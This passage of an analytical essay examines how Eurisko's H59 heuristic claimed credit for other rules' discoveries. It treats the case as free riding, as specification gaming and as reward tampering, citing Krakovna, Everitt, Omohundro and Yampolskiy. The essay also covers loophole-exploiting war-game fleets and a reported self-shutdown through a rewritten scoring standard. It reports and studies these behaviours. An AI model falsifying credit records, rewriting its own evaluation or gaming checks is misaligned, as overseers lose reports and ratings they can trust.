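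Miller and Drexler use an idea from biology, the evolutionarily stable strategy, to predict which kinds of rule would take over. Once such a strategy dominates a population, no other strategy can invade. They list Eurisko's typical stable strategy as "self-rewarding".

Their main illustration is a game that the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in his computer tournaments. Two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Miller and Drexler simulated three strategies in games of 200 moves, with the scores determining how many copies of each strategy entered the next generation:

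- A "sucker" always cooperates.
- A "con man" always defects.
- "Tit for tat" cooperates first and then repeats the other player's last move.

A con man earns 1,000 points from a game with a sucker, but only 204 from a game with tit for tat. Two tit-for-tat players earn 600 each against each other. Con men therefore spread while suckers are common, but they drive down the number of suckers and then die out.

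Eurisko may have had no such limit on H59. In the earlier worked example, an ordinary rule makes two strong conjectures a night and gains 20 points. H59 gains 20 points for every ordinary rule, so it gains 200 points if there are ten, 100 if there are five and 20 if there is one. Its lead shrinks as the ordinary rules disappear, but it never falls behind them. If ten ordinary rules also signed each other's conjectures, they would each gain 200 points a night, and Worth would no longer separate good rules from bad ones.

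This supports the label "self-rewarding", provided that the program gave every listed discoverer full credit. Miller and Drexler did not test the prediction on Eurisko, and they describe many of their paper's points as initial hypotheses. H59 was also one of the first heuristics the program made, so it is weak evidence of what a large population of rules would have become after a long time.

### Free riders in classifier systems

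Other learning programs built from competing rules have had similar trouble. John Holland, a computer scientist and psychologist at the University of Michigan, invented one such family, classifier systems. Reason's *Learning Curve* describes Holland's book *Hidden Order* as an argument that ecosystems, immune systems, economies and some of his adaptive programs share general principles.

A classifier system often needs a chain of rules to reach a useful result, and only the last rule in the chain earns a reward directly. Holland's method for crediting the earlier rules is the bucket brigade, named after a line of people passing buckets of water to a fire. It works roughly as follows:

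1. The system keeps a shared list of messages, some of which describe the outside situation.
2. Each rule whose condition matches a message makes a bid. The bid is a fraction of the rule's strength, a number much like Worth, and is larger for rules with more specific conditions.
3. The winning bidders act, usually by posting new messages.
4. Each winner pays its bid to whichever rules posted the messages it matched.
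5. If an action earns a reward from outside, the rules active at that moment receive it.

Suppose rules A, B and C always act in that order. Each starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its strength, and C's action earns 50 points. A responds to a message from outside, so no other rule receives A's bid.

| Strength after | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Run 1 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
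| Run 2 | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| Run 3 | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |

The reward reaches C on the first run, B on the second and A on the third. No part of the system has to work out that A's early step helped.

Suppose that on the third run a rule F also posts a message that C matches. In the simplest version of the scheme, B and F share C's payment of 17.6 equally. B receives 8.8 and ends the run with a strength of 102.4 instead of 111.2. F receives the other 8.8, although C would have acted on B's message alone. F must also pay a bid, but the bid is small if F's conditions are very general. A rule can also free-ride at the end of the chain by being active when the outside reward arrives.

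Like H59, F gains credit by appearing next to a real contributor. But F's gain comes directly out of B's, while Lenat does not report that H59 took anything from the rules it joined. Classifier systems also commonly choose strong rules as the parents of new ones, so a successful free rider can be a parent of new rules.

### Baum's economy of rules

The computer scientist Eric Baum tried to stop rules from free riding by making them trade with each other. He set out the idea in a 1998 paper, whose abstract appears in the Emergent Epistemology Salon's *Manifesto for an Evolutionary Economics of Intelligence* (2007), a reading group's web page. In the abstract, Baum argues that a collection of rational agents will collaborate only under an appropriate structure. He also reports a result analogous to the first theorem of welfare economics, which says that an ideal competitive market ends in a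 state where nobody can gain without somebody else losing.

The structure has two main rules. The first is conservation of money: agents can pay each other, but new money comes only from outside the system, as a reward. The second is property rights: everything has an owner, and other agents cannot use or change it without buying it. In Baum's program, the Hayek Machine, the agents trade the right to act on the problem:

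1. Each agent examines the current state of the problem, and those whose conditions fit it make a bid.
2. The highest bidder pays its bid to the current owner and becomes the new owner.
3. The new owner acts and keeps any reward that the action earns.
4. The program holds another auction, and the owner collects the next winner's bid.
5. The program deletes agents that run out of money, while rich agents create new ones.

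Suppose an agent pays 30 for the right to act and improves the problem's state, and the next agent pays it 45. The first agent makes a profit of 15. An agent that does nothing must also buy its turn, but it sells the problem in the same state. If it bid 31 to beat a rival's 30, and the rival then buys at 30, it loses 1, and repeated losses bankrupt it.

Baum (1999), in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*, tested the Hayek Machine on Blocks World, a simulated planning problem about moving blocks. It learned to solve more complex problems than any earlier learning algorithm had. Given intermediate rewards and simple features, it learned to solve arbitrary Blocks World problems efficiently. Baum and Durdanovic (2000) also evolved an artificial economy of modules, designed to credit each module for its own contribution. These results show that such a market can support learning,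 but not how much of the gain over other algorithms came from shutting out free riders.

### A price for signing

Miller and Drexler had proposed a market for programs like Eurisko a decade earlier. Each heuristic would pay for its computing time and for the services of other heuristics, in a currency that no heuristic could create. The price of a service would cover its costs plus a royalty for the heuristics that had created the provider. Joint creators would split the royalty as agreed beforehand.

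In the worked example, a market that charged every listed discoverer a flat fee per conjecture could not stop H59 without also removing the reward for discovery. With a fee of 4 points, H59 would gain 120 points a night instead of 200, and an ordinary rule would gain 12 instead of 20, so H59 would still earn ten times as much. A fee of 10 points would reduce both gains to zero.

If H59 instead has to give the real discoverer points for each signature, the result depends on whether the program awards 10 points to every name on the list or splits 10 points per conjecture equally among the names. The table shows the points gained each night.

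| Price of a signature | Ordinary rule, 10 per name | H59, 10 per name | Ordinary rule, 10 split | H59, 10 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 200 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 24 | 160 | 14 | 60 |
| 5 | 30 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 | 40 | 0 | 30 | −100 |

If the program awards 10 points per name, H59 gains nothing when it gives the discoverer 10 points for a false entry. But if it gives only 5, the discoverer earns 15 points for a conjecture instead of 10, and H59 earns 5. Both gain because the program creates 10 extra points for the extra name, so rules that sold signatures would do better than rules that refused.

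Miller and Drexler anticipated this kind of arrangement, arguing that if a program banned only direct self-reward, "conspiracies" of rules that rewarded each other would arise. In their example, a heuristic that keeps receiving high ratings from a particular judge passes some of its resources back to the judge. This increases the influence of a judge that already rates the heuristic highly, rather than improving the rating itself.

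If the 10 points are split, H59 makes no profit by buying the signature for 5, and the discoverer earns exactly what it would have earned without H59. The discoverer loses if it sells for less, and H59 loses if it buys for more. No price benefits both, because H59 adds nothing to the value of the conjecture.

A rule that makes a real contribution could still gain by signing. Suppose a second rule raises a conjecture's value to 16 points, or 8 for each name. The discoverer gains if it receives more than 2 points for the signature, and the second rule gains if it gives up fewer than 8, so any amount in between benefits both.

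The market therefore needs a fixed reward and an owner that can refuse a bad offer. It must also stop other rules from writing to the owner's records without paying. The relevant protection is what Miller and Drexler call encapsulation, a barrier that prevents one part of a program from seizing or altering what another part owns. Their trademark rule would not stop such writing, because it forbids putting another's name on one's own product, and H59 put its own name on others' products.

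The heuristics would have to be unable to tamper with either the barrier or the currency, so this proposal also relies on protected code. Miller and Drexler object that Lenat's meta-level works only if it contains everything that assigns ratings, which would stop a large part of the program from evolving. A currency involves no judgement about which heuristics are good, so heuristics that rate others could remain open to change.

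The money would come from an outside funder, ultimately the program's human users, who would pay only for end results. A heuristic could still profit by selling something worthless that looked valuable. Miller and Drexler expect some fraud to survive, because eliminating it would require the system to understand every promise one part could make to another, but they expect buyers to become wary and switch to other sellers. They do not report trying the market on Eurisko.

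### How far the comparison holds

Parasites reproduce. In his essay *Viruses of the Mind*, the biologist Richard Dawkins explains that cells are so good at copying DNA that they also copy viruses and other parasitic DNA. Eurisko had something like this machinery in the heuristics that made variants of other heuristics. But a high Worth in Eurisko mainly meant survival and a better chance of running, whereas a high score in Miller and Drexler's simulation meant more copies. H59 lasted and prospered in Lenat's account, but he does not report any copies of it.

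Parasites also harm their hosts, and whether H59 did so depends on the unpublished scoring formula. If every listed discoverer received full credit, the ordinary rules in the example would still gain 20 points a night, and H59 would be closer to a commensal, an organism that benefits from another without harming it. If the discoverers split the credit, the ordinary rules would gain only 10 points.

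H59 could also have harmed other rules by using computing time. Miller and Drexler compare this to the overuse of common land, since a rule gains from the time it uses, while the other rules bear most of the harm. But H59 would have used very little of it, so the self-triggering heuristic that Johnson describes fits their definition of a parasite better.

Hall's *Another Type of Predator-Prey Interaction?* describes a scheme that separates predators from parasites more exactly, by how many victims the attacker uses in each stage of its life, how the attack affects their fitness, whether its success depends on the intensity of the attack, and, for parasites, whether the host must die. A typical parasite uses one host at a time. H59 attached itself to the work of every rule that produced a strong conjecture, which makes it more like a mosquito, and none of its targets had to die. Lenat's account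 does not settle how H59 affected its targets' fitness or whether its success depended on the intensity of its attack.

Parasites in the full sense exist in software. Zaman (2014), in *Host-Symbiont Coevolution in Digital and Microbial Systems*, studied hosts and parasites evolving against each other in Avida, a system of self-copying programs that mutate and compete for processor time. A researcher can count an Avida parasite's descendants and measure how much it harms its hosts, but Lenat published neither figure for H59. "Free rider" is therefore a safer term for H59 than "parasite", because it requires only that the rule benefited without contributing.

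The elimination rule fits the parasite comparison even less well. Lenat does not report that it earned any credit, and it did not depend on other rules. It called for deleting other rules, which is closer to predation, and also for deleting itself. It resembles a harmful mutation that removes its own carrier, except that Eurisko deleted the rule by following the rule's own instruction, not because it performed badly, as selection would have.

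The population view suggests a more dangerous variant, a rule that called for deleting every machine-made heuristic except itself and so would have outlasted the others. The exemption would have taken one extra condition, like the one Eurisko added to R26. Lenat does not report that such a rule ever appeared.

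## The specification gaming view and how catalogues tell the story

The parasite view explains how H59 could thrive but leaves out what Lenat wanted from the program, which is where the specification gaming view starts. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post for the AI laboratory DeepMind, defines the term as "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Its everyday example is a student who is rewarded for good homework and copies someone else's answers instead of learning the material.

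They also describe a robot arm that had to put a red Lego block on a blue one. The researchers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Flipping the red block raises that face and is much easier than stacking, so the arm learned to flip it.

### How well H59 fits the definition

Lenat wanted Eurisko to find heuristics that would lead it to further discoveries, but the program seems to have judged heuristics by the discoveries credited to them. H59 discovered nothing, but it added its name to the credits for other heuristics' discoveries, leaving their names in place. It therefore scored about as well as any heuristic could without doing what Lenat wanted.

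The definition concerns behaviour, so H59 can count as specification gaming without having wished to cheat. In a comment on Krakovna's blog, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database*, a reader objects that words like "gaming" and "hack" suggest a system that knows what the user intends and decides to violate it. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this implication by attributing the behaviour to the specification rather than the learning algorithm. Lenat took a similar view, blaming the way the program evaluated its rules.

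In their account of specification gaming, Krakovna and colleagues argue that even when a specification is only slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer one misses it and ends up closer to what the designer wanted. Eurisko's history fits this loosely. When each heuristic was a large block of code, almost every machine-made rule was useless, and a rule that does nothing cannot exploit a scoring system. H59 appeared after Lenat had split the code into small fields and the program had begun to make rules that worked. But this is only one case, and H59 was a simple rule that turned up early rather than an intricate solution found after a long search.

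H59 fits the definition of specification gaming least well at the word "literal". The Lego reward was a formula, and flipping the block verifiably increases it. Lenat did not publish the formula for Worth, so the specification H59 satisfied can only be inferred from its rating. If the rule was to reward the listed discoverers, H59 satisfied it literally. If the rule was to reward whichever heuristics had made the discovery, H59 did not satisfy it and only falsified the record, which is closer to tampering with the evaluator.

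H59 also differs from the robot arm in how it came to score well. The arm was trained by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts an agent's behaviour to earn more reward. Lenat describes nothing that adjusted H59 in this way. Eurisko made the rule, and its Worth rose after it put its name on conjectures. The high rating may have kept H59 in use, but it did not produce the behaviour.

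### How H59 entered the catalogues

H59 became a stock example through a journalist's article, dated 13 August 1984, rather than through Lenat's paper. Johnson, the journalist, ended the article by writing that the heuristic had, in effect, "learned how to cheat". Lenat's word was "finessing", which card players use for a legitimate manoeuvre. A few sentences before the end, Johnson had introduced the same story as one of the bugs that any program has, so the article treats H59's behaviour as both a bug and cheating.

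Stuart Armstrong, who writes about AI safety, copied Johnson's passage into *Examples of AI’s behaving badly*, a list on the LessWrong forum that predates the one Krakovna began in 2018. He gave the passage the heading "Algorithms claiming credit in Eurisko". He left out the remark about bugs and the closing line about cheating but kept the sentence about a heuristic that triggered itself in an endless loop. The heading doesn't cover that heuristic, which claimed no credit.

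Another item on Armstrong's list has much the same structure as H59. Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, and rewarded it whenever it made progress. It learned to ride in tiny circles near the start, because it lost no reward for riding away from the goal. If each metre of progress earned 1 point, a circle that took the bicycle 5 metres towards the goal and 5 metres back would earn 5 points every lap. If each metre of retreat also lost 1 point, a lap would earn nothing. Eurisko may have lacked a similar penalty, since Lenat mentions none for a rule that put its name on a conjecture it had not made.

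Armstrong's readers checked some of the items. One looked into a story about computer-controlled ships in the game *Elite Dangerous* that had acquired unintended superweapons, and concluded that a networking bug was the cause, not a program that had learned anything. The same reader thought another item was a case of biased data, and wrote that the rest checked out. Others discussed a well-known story, not on the list, about a neural network that seemed to recognise tanks but had learned to recognise cloudy weather. They wondered whether it was an urban legend, and one traced it to a talk by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. H59 is better sourced, because the man who built the program described it in a journal article, but the catalogues cite the journalist.

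Catherine Olsson, an AI researcher, also collected examples, and she and Armstrong are both credited for the H59 entry on the master list. Krakovna (2018) combined their lists with several others in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, posted on 2 April 2018, and invited readers to send in more cases. Armstrong's follow-up, *The many ways AIs behave badly*, then directed readers to her list. It discussed programs that evolve by mutation and selection, some of which had learned to underperform on a test to get a higher score later.

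Krakovna's *Specification gaming examples in AI* includes a solution only if it literally satisfies the stated objective but fails to solve the problem as the designer intended. A solution that is merely surprising does not qualify. She admits that the category is "somewhat vague" and narrows it to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions".

H59 easily passes this test because it discovered nothing and still reached almost the top rating. Several of Eurisko's other failures do not pass. H12′, the copy of H12 with OR in place of AND, was a poor rule that the program rated as poor and deleted. Eurisko drew a reasonable lesson from its energy guns but based it on the wrong cause, and nothing gained from the mistake.

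The list had 30 examples when it first appeared, and readers soon sent in 20 more. It had about 60 by 21 April 2020, when DeepMind published its post. The argument for a long list is that a reader can think of a way to close any one loophole, but this objection sounds less convincing after fifty examples. Lenat had reached a similar view from Eurisko alone. He thought its rules could get round any ordinary safeguard. But the list cannot show how common the behaviour is, because people send in striking cases and nobody counts the programs that behaved as intended. Eurisko made hundreds of heuristics, and the master list has an entry for one of them.

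The current version of the list is the spreadsheet linked from Krakovna's blog post. According to Longterm Wiki, the post in March 2026 included thanks to Peter Vamplew for help with "more structured and informative descriptions". Longterm Wiki also puts the number of examples in the hundreds, far more than the 2020 figure. *Specification Gaming Examples*, an undated public copy of the spreadsheet, includes a case from 2021 and has only 74 lines, including headings. Forum authors were still linking to *Specification gaming examples in AI* in July 2026.

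The two Eurisko entries in the copy of the catalogue rest on sources from 1983 and 1984, about ten years before Karl Sims's evolved creatures, another standard example. People applied the label "early specification gaming" decades later, and neither Lenat nor Johnson used the term.

### How the wording changed

The copy has an entry called "Eurisko - authorship". *Specification Gaming Examples* describes the case in one line, as that of a "game-playing agent" that earns points by passing itself off as the author of valuable items. A later dataset expands this into separate fields for the intended goal, the behaviour and the misspecified goal. The story changed at each step:

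| Version | What signs | What it signs | What rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenat | H59, a machine-made heuristic | New conjectures with a high Worth | The Worth of H59 |
| Johnson | A newly discovered heuristic | The new concepts with the highest Worth | The Worth of that heuristic |
| *Specification Gaming Examples* | A game-playing agent | High-value items | The agent's points |
| Later dataset | The Eurisko algorithm | The new concepts with the highest Worth | The Worth of heuristics attributed to the algorithm |

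Eurisko played games, including the war game, tic-tac-toe and Go. But Lenat reports H59 in his account of heuretics, where the program was looking for better heuristics and had no opponent or game score. A reader of Johnson's article could assume that the run was a game, because Johnson opens with the war game and says only that the credit-claiming rule appeared "during one run". "Points" then suggests something like a video game score, whereas Worth was the program's rating of its own parts.

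The more serious change is that the catalogue entry has the whole program putting its own name on things to raise its own score. In Lenat's account, one rule among many, H59, benefited from a flaw in how the program rated its rules. The conjectures carried H59's name, not Eurisko's, and the false entries distorted the program's own ratings. Someone who knows only the entry could take it as a case of an agent deceiving its user. Lenat was misled for a time, but only because he relied on a rating that was already wrong inside the program.

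The later dataset corrects some of this. It gives the intended goal as discovering valuable heuristics, which agrees with Lenat. But the misspecified goal it lists, to maximise the Worth of heuristics attributed to the algorithm, appears in neither original account. Eurisko had no single quantity to maximise, since it worked through agendas of tasks and used Worth only as a guide. The dataset's table needs a misspecified goal for every case, so one had to be made up for Eurisko.

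The dataset also classifies Eurisko as a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them with a fixed function, and makes new candidates by randomly mutating and combining the best. Eurisko did some of this. Johnson describes its method as "not unlike genetic evolution", and its changes to the war-game fleets were random at first, but it soon used heuristics to decide which changes to try.

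The label also hides the reason for Lenat's remedy. In an ordinary genetic algorithm, the candidates cannot edit the scoring function, so the designer can correct it and run the program again. Eurisko's rules could edit the code that scored them, so Lenat thought a correction would not be enough.

### The fleets and whose rules they gamed

The list has another Eurisko entry, "Eurisko - fleet", supplied by Haym Hirsh. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, the program won the war-game tournament two years in a row by exploiting loopholes in the rules, for example by spending its trillion credits on "a very large number of stationary and defenseless ships". The entry cites Lenat's 1983 paper as its source, but the title and link beside his name are those of Johnson's article.

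The loopholes are real, and the word is Lenat's own. Lenat writes that what Eurisko found were "unrealistic loopholes" that the game's designers had not foreseen, and he gives the crew rule as an example. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the largest power of 10 below its current size, so a crew of 370 fell to 100 and a crew of 82 fell to 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101:

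| Crew aboard (99 needed) | After one hit | After two hits |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 101 | 100 | 10 |

Two extra people made each ship immune to its first crew hit, because the hit cut the crew from 101 to 100, which was still enough to run the ship. With only one extra person, the hit would have cut the crew from 100 to 10.

Most of the ships also carried a single laser among their 50 or so weapon batteries. Lenat explains that the laser was there to absorb damage rather than to fight, because the game had a "somewhat unrealistic" way of deciding what a hit destroyed. The rule on repairs was another loophole, because a losing player could put one ship in the front line, withdraw the others, repair them and in effect start the battle again. Eurisko's tiny ship was almost impossible to hit, so it could hold the line for as long as the repairs took. In the 1981 final,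 Lenat pointed this out to his opponent, who did a few calculations and surrendered. The organisers prohibited repairs the next year.

The "stationary and defenseless" ships in the catalogue entry match neither winning fleet. In 1981 Eurisko entered 96 ships, 75 of them of a single slow, heavily armoured type. They won by outlasting the enemy. In the most common battle, Eurisko's 96 ships faced about 20 large ones. The first exchange of fire left 81 against 15, the second left 70 against 11, and two more left 46 against 1. Most of the 1982 ships were very fast and had no armour. The closest match to the entry is a couple of special ships in the 1981 fleet, which had the slowest possible engines and no armour. They were meant to destroy tiny ships like Eurisko's own, but no opponent had brought any, so Lenat never needed them.

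Whether the fleets are specification gaming depends on whose specification is meant. Lenat writes that "our goal was to win the tournament, not break new ground in real warfare". Eurisko's fleets won twice, so the program satisfied both the letter and the intention of his objective.

The game's designers had modelled it mathematically and concluded that the best fleet was about 20 very large ships. Most entrants brought something close to that, and the first design Lenat gave Eurisko to work on was similar. The rules were the organisers' specification of a good contest, and a fleet that won by exploiting the damage rules satisfied them without producing the kind of contest the organisers had in mind. Lenat reports that the tournament directors were "chagrined" and rewrote the rules. He told Johnson that after his second win they said they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and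 won again, and he stopped entering.

By the DeepMind definition, the fleets gamed the organisers' specification, not Lenat's. Lenat designed the program and was a willing participant. He supplied the starting fleet and reviewed the results each morning, although popular retellings say Eurisko worked everything out without his advice. He credits the program with finding the loopholes and takes some of the credit for recognising which were valuable.

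Krakovna and colleagues allow for this double reading. They argue that when researchers use Atari games to test learning algorithms, it does not matter whether an agent wins through a loophole, and a clever exploit is a good sign, but when somebody wants the blocks stacked, the same cleverness is a problem. They place surprising solutions on a spectrum from the flipped Lego block to Move 37, an unexpected and pivotal move that the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol, and add that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds apart.

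If Lenat had wanted to learn how to design real warships, the same fleets would fall elsewhere on that spectrum. They would have been a failure, since he says that little of what Eurisko found may apply to real naval design. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a simulated robot meant to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They trace this to mistaken assumptions about the simulator's physics. Similarly, Lenat says of the war game that any 100-page model of the real world is bound to be incomplete. He counted this as an advantage because it left a large space that few people had explored.

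H59 is a better example of specification gaming than the tournament fleets, because it exploited a gap in scoring that Lenat had set himself and missed his aim. He changed the program in response, whereas he entered the fleets when Eurisko found gaps in the tournament rules.

### The elimination rule

None of these catalogues has an entry for the elimination rule, the heuristic that called for deleting every machine-made heuristic, probably because their accounts of Eurisko's faults come from Johnson, who does not mention it. The closest match is an unsourced reader's comment under Armstrong's list. According to the comment, Eurisko kept shutting itself down overnight because it had made a heuristic that doing nothing was better than doing something wrong, and Lenat stopped this with code that the program could not reach. Lenat does not report this, and he introduced the protected code because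 of H59.

The commenter's version would have been a good candidate for the list, because a program that loses points only for mistakes can get a perfect score by stopping. The elimination rule, as Lenat describes it, is a poor candidate because specification gaming needs an objective that the behaviour satisfies, and he does not report that the rule gained Worth or that the program rated the deletions as a success.

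A different measure could have made it a case of gaming. Suppose that Eurisko had 50 hand-written heuristics with an average Worth of 600 and 20 machine-made ones with an average of 300, and that Lenat judged the program by the average Worth of all its heuristics. The average before the deletions would be:

(50 × 600 + 20 × 300) / 70 ≈ 514

Deleting all 20 machine-made heuristics would raise the average to 600, but the program would lose everything it had learned about making heuristics. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists a similar real case, in which GenProg, an automatic software repair program, had to fix a faulty sorting program. The test checked only that the output was in order, so it accepted GenProg's fix, which made the program output an empty list. Lenat mentions no average or other overall score that the elimination rule could have improved. Without one, the rule was simply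 a bad heuristic, which Krakovna's test excludes.

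## The tampering view and whether protecting the scorer is enough

If Lenat meant Eurisko to reward only the heuristics that actually made discoveries, H59 falsified the record that the scoring code read. On this view, it corrupted the evaluation, which AI researchers call wireheading or reward tampering.

### Wireheading and counterfeit utility

The term "wireheading" comes from experiments on rats in the 1950s. *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014) describes how James Olds and Peter Milner implanted an electrode in the reward area of a rat's brain and let the rat press a lever to give itself a small shock. The rat pressed the lever without rest and would cross an electrified grid to reach it. It lost interest in food, sleep and sex, and died early. Yampolskiy uses the word for any case in which an agent triggers its reward system directly instead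 of doing what normally brings the reward.

Counterfeit utility is a wider idea that Yampolskiy takes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Economists use "utility" for a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome, and an agent gets counterfeit utility when it gets the number without the outcome. People use money to measure the value of goods and services, and a counterfeiter gets money without providing either. Schools use grades to measure understanding, and some students bribe teachers or break into the school's computers to change their grades. Some companies pay for favourable reviews of their products.

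In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification and their ways of measuring utility from corruption. He uses Eurisko as an example of what can go wrong. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Omohundro calls the self-crediting rule a "parasite". Like Miller and Drexler, he describes it as signing other rules, but Lenat's H59 signed conjectures.

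Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his presentation of the paper, uses the example of an imaginary chess robot that counts its wins in an internal register. If its designer tells it to make that number as large as possible, a part of the robot's program can increase the number without playing chess. Omohundro says the problem goes away if the designer defines utility in terms of what should happen in the world.

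Eurisko's Worth values played the same role as the chess robot's register. Lenat wanted discoveries, but the program could respond only to its records of them, and H59 changed those records. The chess robot has the same difficulty even under Omohundro's better definition, which values games won regardless of what the register contains. The robot still needs evidence of how many games it has won, and that evidence can be wrong.

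Eurisko did not protect its ratings from H59, so Lenat had to do it. This is a weak counterexample to Omohundro's prediction that an advanced system would protect its ratings, because he is discussing systems that can model the future effects of their own actions, and he expects them to become careful about changing themselves. Eurisko had no single goal that a false rating would have frustrated. It used Worth to choose between rules, and nothing in Lenat's account suggests that it could have recognised a false rating as a threat.

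### Changing the function and changing its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives the most exact definitions. It considers agents that choose actions to increase the total reward they observe. This observed reward depends on an implemented reward function, usually a computer program that turns information about the world into a number, and on the mechanism that supplies that information. It may differ from the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer had in mind. Reward tampering is inappropriate influence on the process that produces the observed reward, which weakens the link between that reward and the task.

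Everitt and colleagues divide reward tampering into two kinds:

- **Reward function tampering** is inappropriate influence on the implemented function. An agent might edit the function's source code, overwrite its output or interfere with the feedback that trains it.
- **Input tampering** is inappropriate influence on the information that the function receives. One of their hypothetical examples is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination and stops driving.

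They illustrate both kinds with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks, so two diamonds and one rock earn 1. In the version with input tampering, the agent and the reward function both see only four tiles near the agent. By visiting a special tile, the agent can add a fake diamond to this view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. It earns the most by covering all four tiles with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area, because the reward function still counts correctly but its input now shows the fake diamonds.

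Everitt and colleagues analyse such cases with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows lead from causes to effects. An agent can gain by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path from the agent's actions to its reward. For Eurisko, the agent would be a single heuristic and the reward its Worth. The diagram would then contain at least four paths:

| What the heuristic does | Path to a higher Worth |
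|---|---|
| Makes a discovery | Action → new conjecture → list of discoverers → scoring code → Worth |
| Falsifies the record | Action → list of discoverers → scoring code → Worth |
| Changes the scoring code | Action → scoring code → Worth |
| Overwrites its own rating | Action → Worth |

H59 falsified the record of which heuristics had helped to make a conjecture. As Lenat reports it, the rule left the scoring code alone and added its own name to a list that the code must have read, directly or indirectly. By Everitt and colleagues' definition, this is input tampering, in which an agent changes the relationship between the facts that matter for the task and the information the reward function receives, beyond the range the designer intended. The relevant fact here was who had made the conjecture. A name on the list had been evidence that the heuristic helped to make it, but H59's name showed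 only that the conjecture had a high Worth.

A path in a diagram shows only that influence is possible. Lenat gives evidence for the path H59 took, but not for the last two. He describes no rule that edited the scoring code to raise its own Worth, or that gave itself a Worth of 1000.

Overwriting a rating would be the closest match to the rat and its lever. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes a demonstration program in which an agent moves around a grid containing a tile that lets it modify its own sensors. After the agent visits the tile, every reward reads as the largest whole number that the programming language can safely represent, about 10¹⁶. It could not earn that much on the grid without tampering, so an agent that maximizes only reward does best to visit the tile. In Eurisko, a rule that overwrote its Worth would have gained at most 1000, and possibly not for long. If the program recalculated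 Worth from its records, the next calculation would have replaced the false number, but a false name on a list would still have counted.

### Whether "tampering" is the right word

Everitt and colleagues define tampering by what the designer assumed would hold, whether or not the designer enforced it. Taping a picture to a camera lens, for example, is tampering even if nobody forbade it. What H59 did can therefore count as tampering even though it broke no barrier, since Lenat had built Eurisko so that its rules could edit its records.

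A stronger objection is that the scoring formula is unpublished. A list with room for several names may have allowed credit for lesser contributions, such as supplying an example or suggesting the task. Some rules may then have legitimately added their names to conjectures they had not proposed. H59 still contributed nothing in Lenat's account, but the boundary between generous and false credit would depend on scoring rules he did not describe.

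The tampering reading also overlaps with specification gaming. Everitt and colleagues say that reward tampering excludes the "gaming" of a reward function, but later they call input tampering a variety of gaming in which false information fools the function. H59 fits the later statement well. An agent can also game a function without false information, by reaching a state to which the designer mistakenly gave a high reward, as the robot arm did when it flipped the Lego block.

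The terms vary between authors too. Everitt and colleagues note that some people use "wireheading" for tampering with the reward function. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines it as manipulation of the measurement process, a subset of reward hacking specific to tampering with the observation channel. H59 is wireheading under the 2025 definition if the list of discoverers counts as an observation channel, but not under the narrower definition, which covers only tampering with the reward function.

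The 2025 paper separates wireheading from other reward hacking because they need different solutions. A designer can correct a badly chosen objective by choosing a better one. But if Lenat had rewritten Eurisko's objective as "reward only the true discoverer", the scoring code would still have used the list to identify the discoverer.

### The nights when Eurisko did nothing

Eurisko may also have supplied an example of the other kind of tampering. Yampolskiy wrote that examples of wireheading by machines were very rare, and he took both of his from Eurisko. One was the parasite rule. For the other, he quotes Lenat, with the date 1983, as saying that after running overnight the program was often in a state "best described as 'dead'" the next morning. It had changed its rules of judgement so that making no errors counted as much as making new discoveries. It could then meet its new goal by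 doing nothing for the rest of the night.

This is a fuller version of the story in the reader's comment under Armstrong's list, and Yampolskiy's attribution makes that story more credible. It is still less well supported than the H59 story. Lenat does not include it in the part of his journal article that reports H59 and the elimination rule, although it would have suited the discussion of strange bugs.

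If the quotation is accurate, Eurisko changed the standard itself, which is reward function tampering. Suppose the program makes 3 discoveries in a 12-hour night and makes errors in 6 of those hours. The original standard gives 10 points for each discovery. The new one also gives 10 points for each hour without an error.

| Standard | Working all night | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Discoveries only | 3 × 10 = 30 | 0 |
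| Discoveries and error-free hours | 30 + 6 × 10 = 90 | 12 × 10 = 120 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how the records could all be true and the result still useless. The error count is accurate, because a program that does nothing makes no errors.

Everitt and colleagues discuss a defence against this kind of change, which they call current-RF optimisation. The agent judges a plan by its current reward function, even if the plan would change that function later. In the example, the plan "adopt the new standard and then stop" scores 0 under the original standard and working all night scores 30, so the agent keeps working. This defence would not have stopped H59, which earned its points under the existing standard. A true count of discoveries per rule would have exposed H59, but it would not have flagged the nights when Eurisko stopped.

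### Protecting the code and checking the record

Yampolskiy says Lenat's remedy was to separate the source code of the reward function from the code that Eurisko could modify. This is more specific than Lenat's own description. If it is literally correct, the remedy was better suited to preventing the overnight shutdowns than to stopping H59, because Eurisko could no longer have revised its standard of judgement, but H59 could still have added its name to conjectures.

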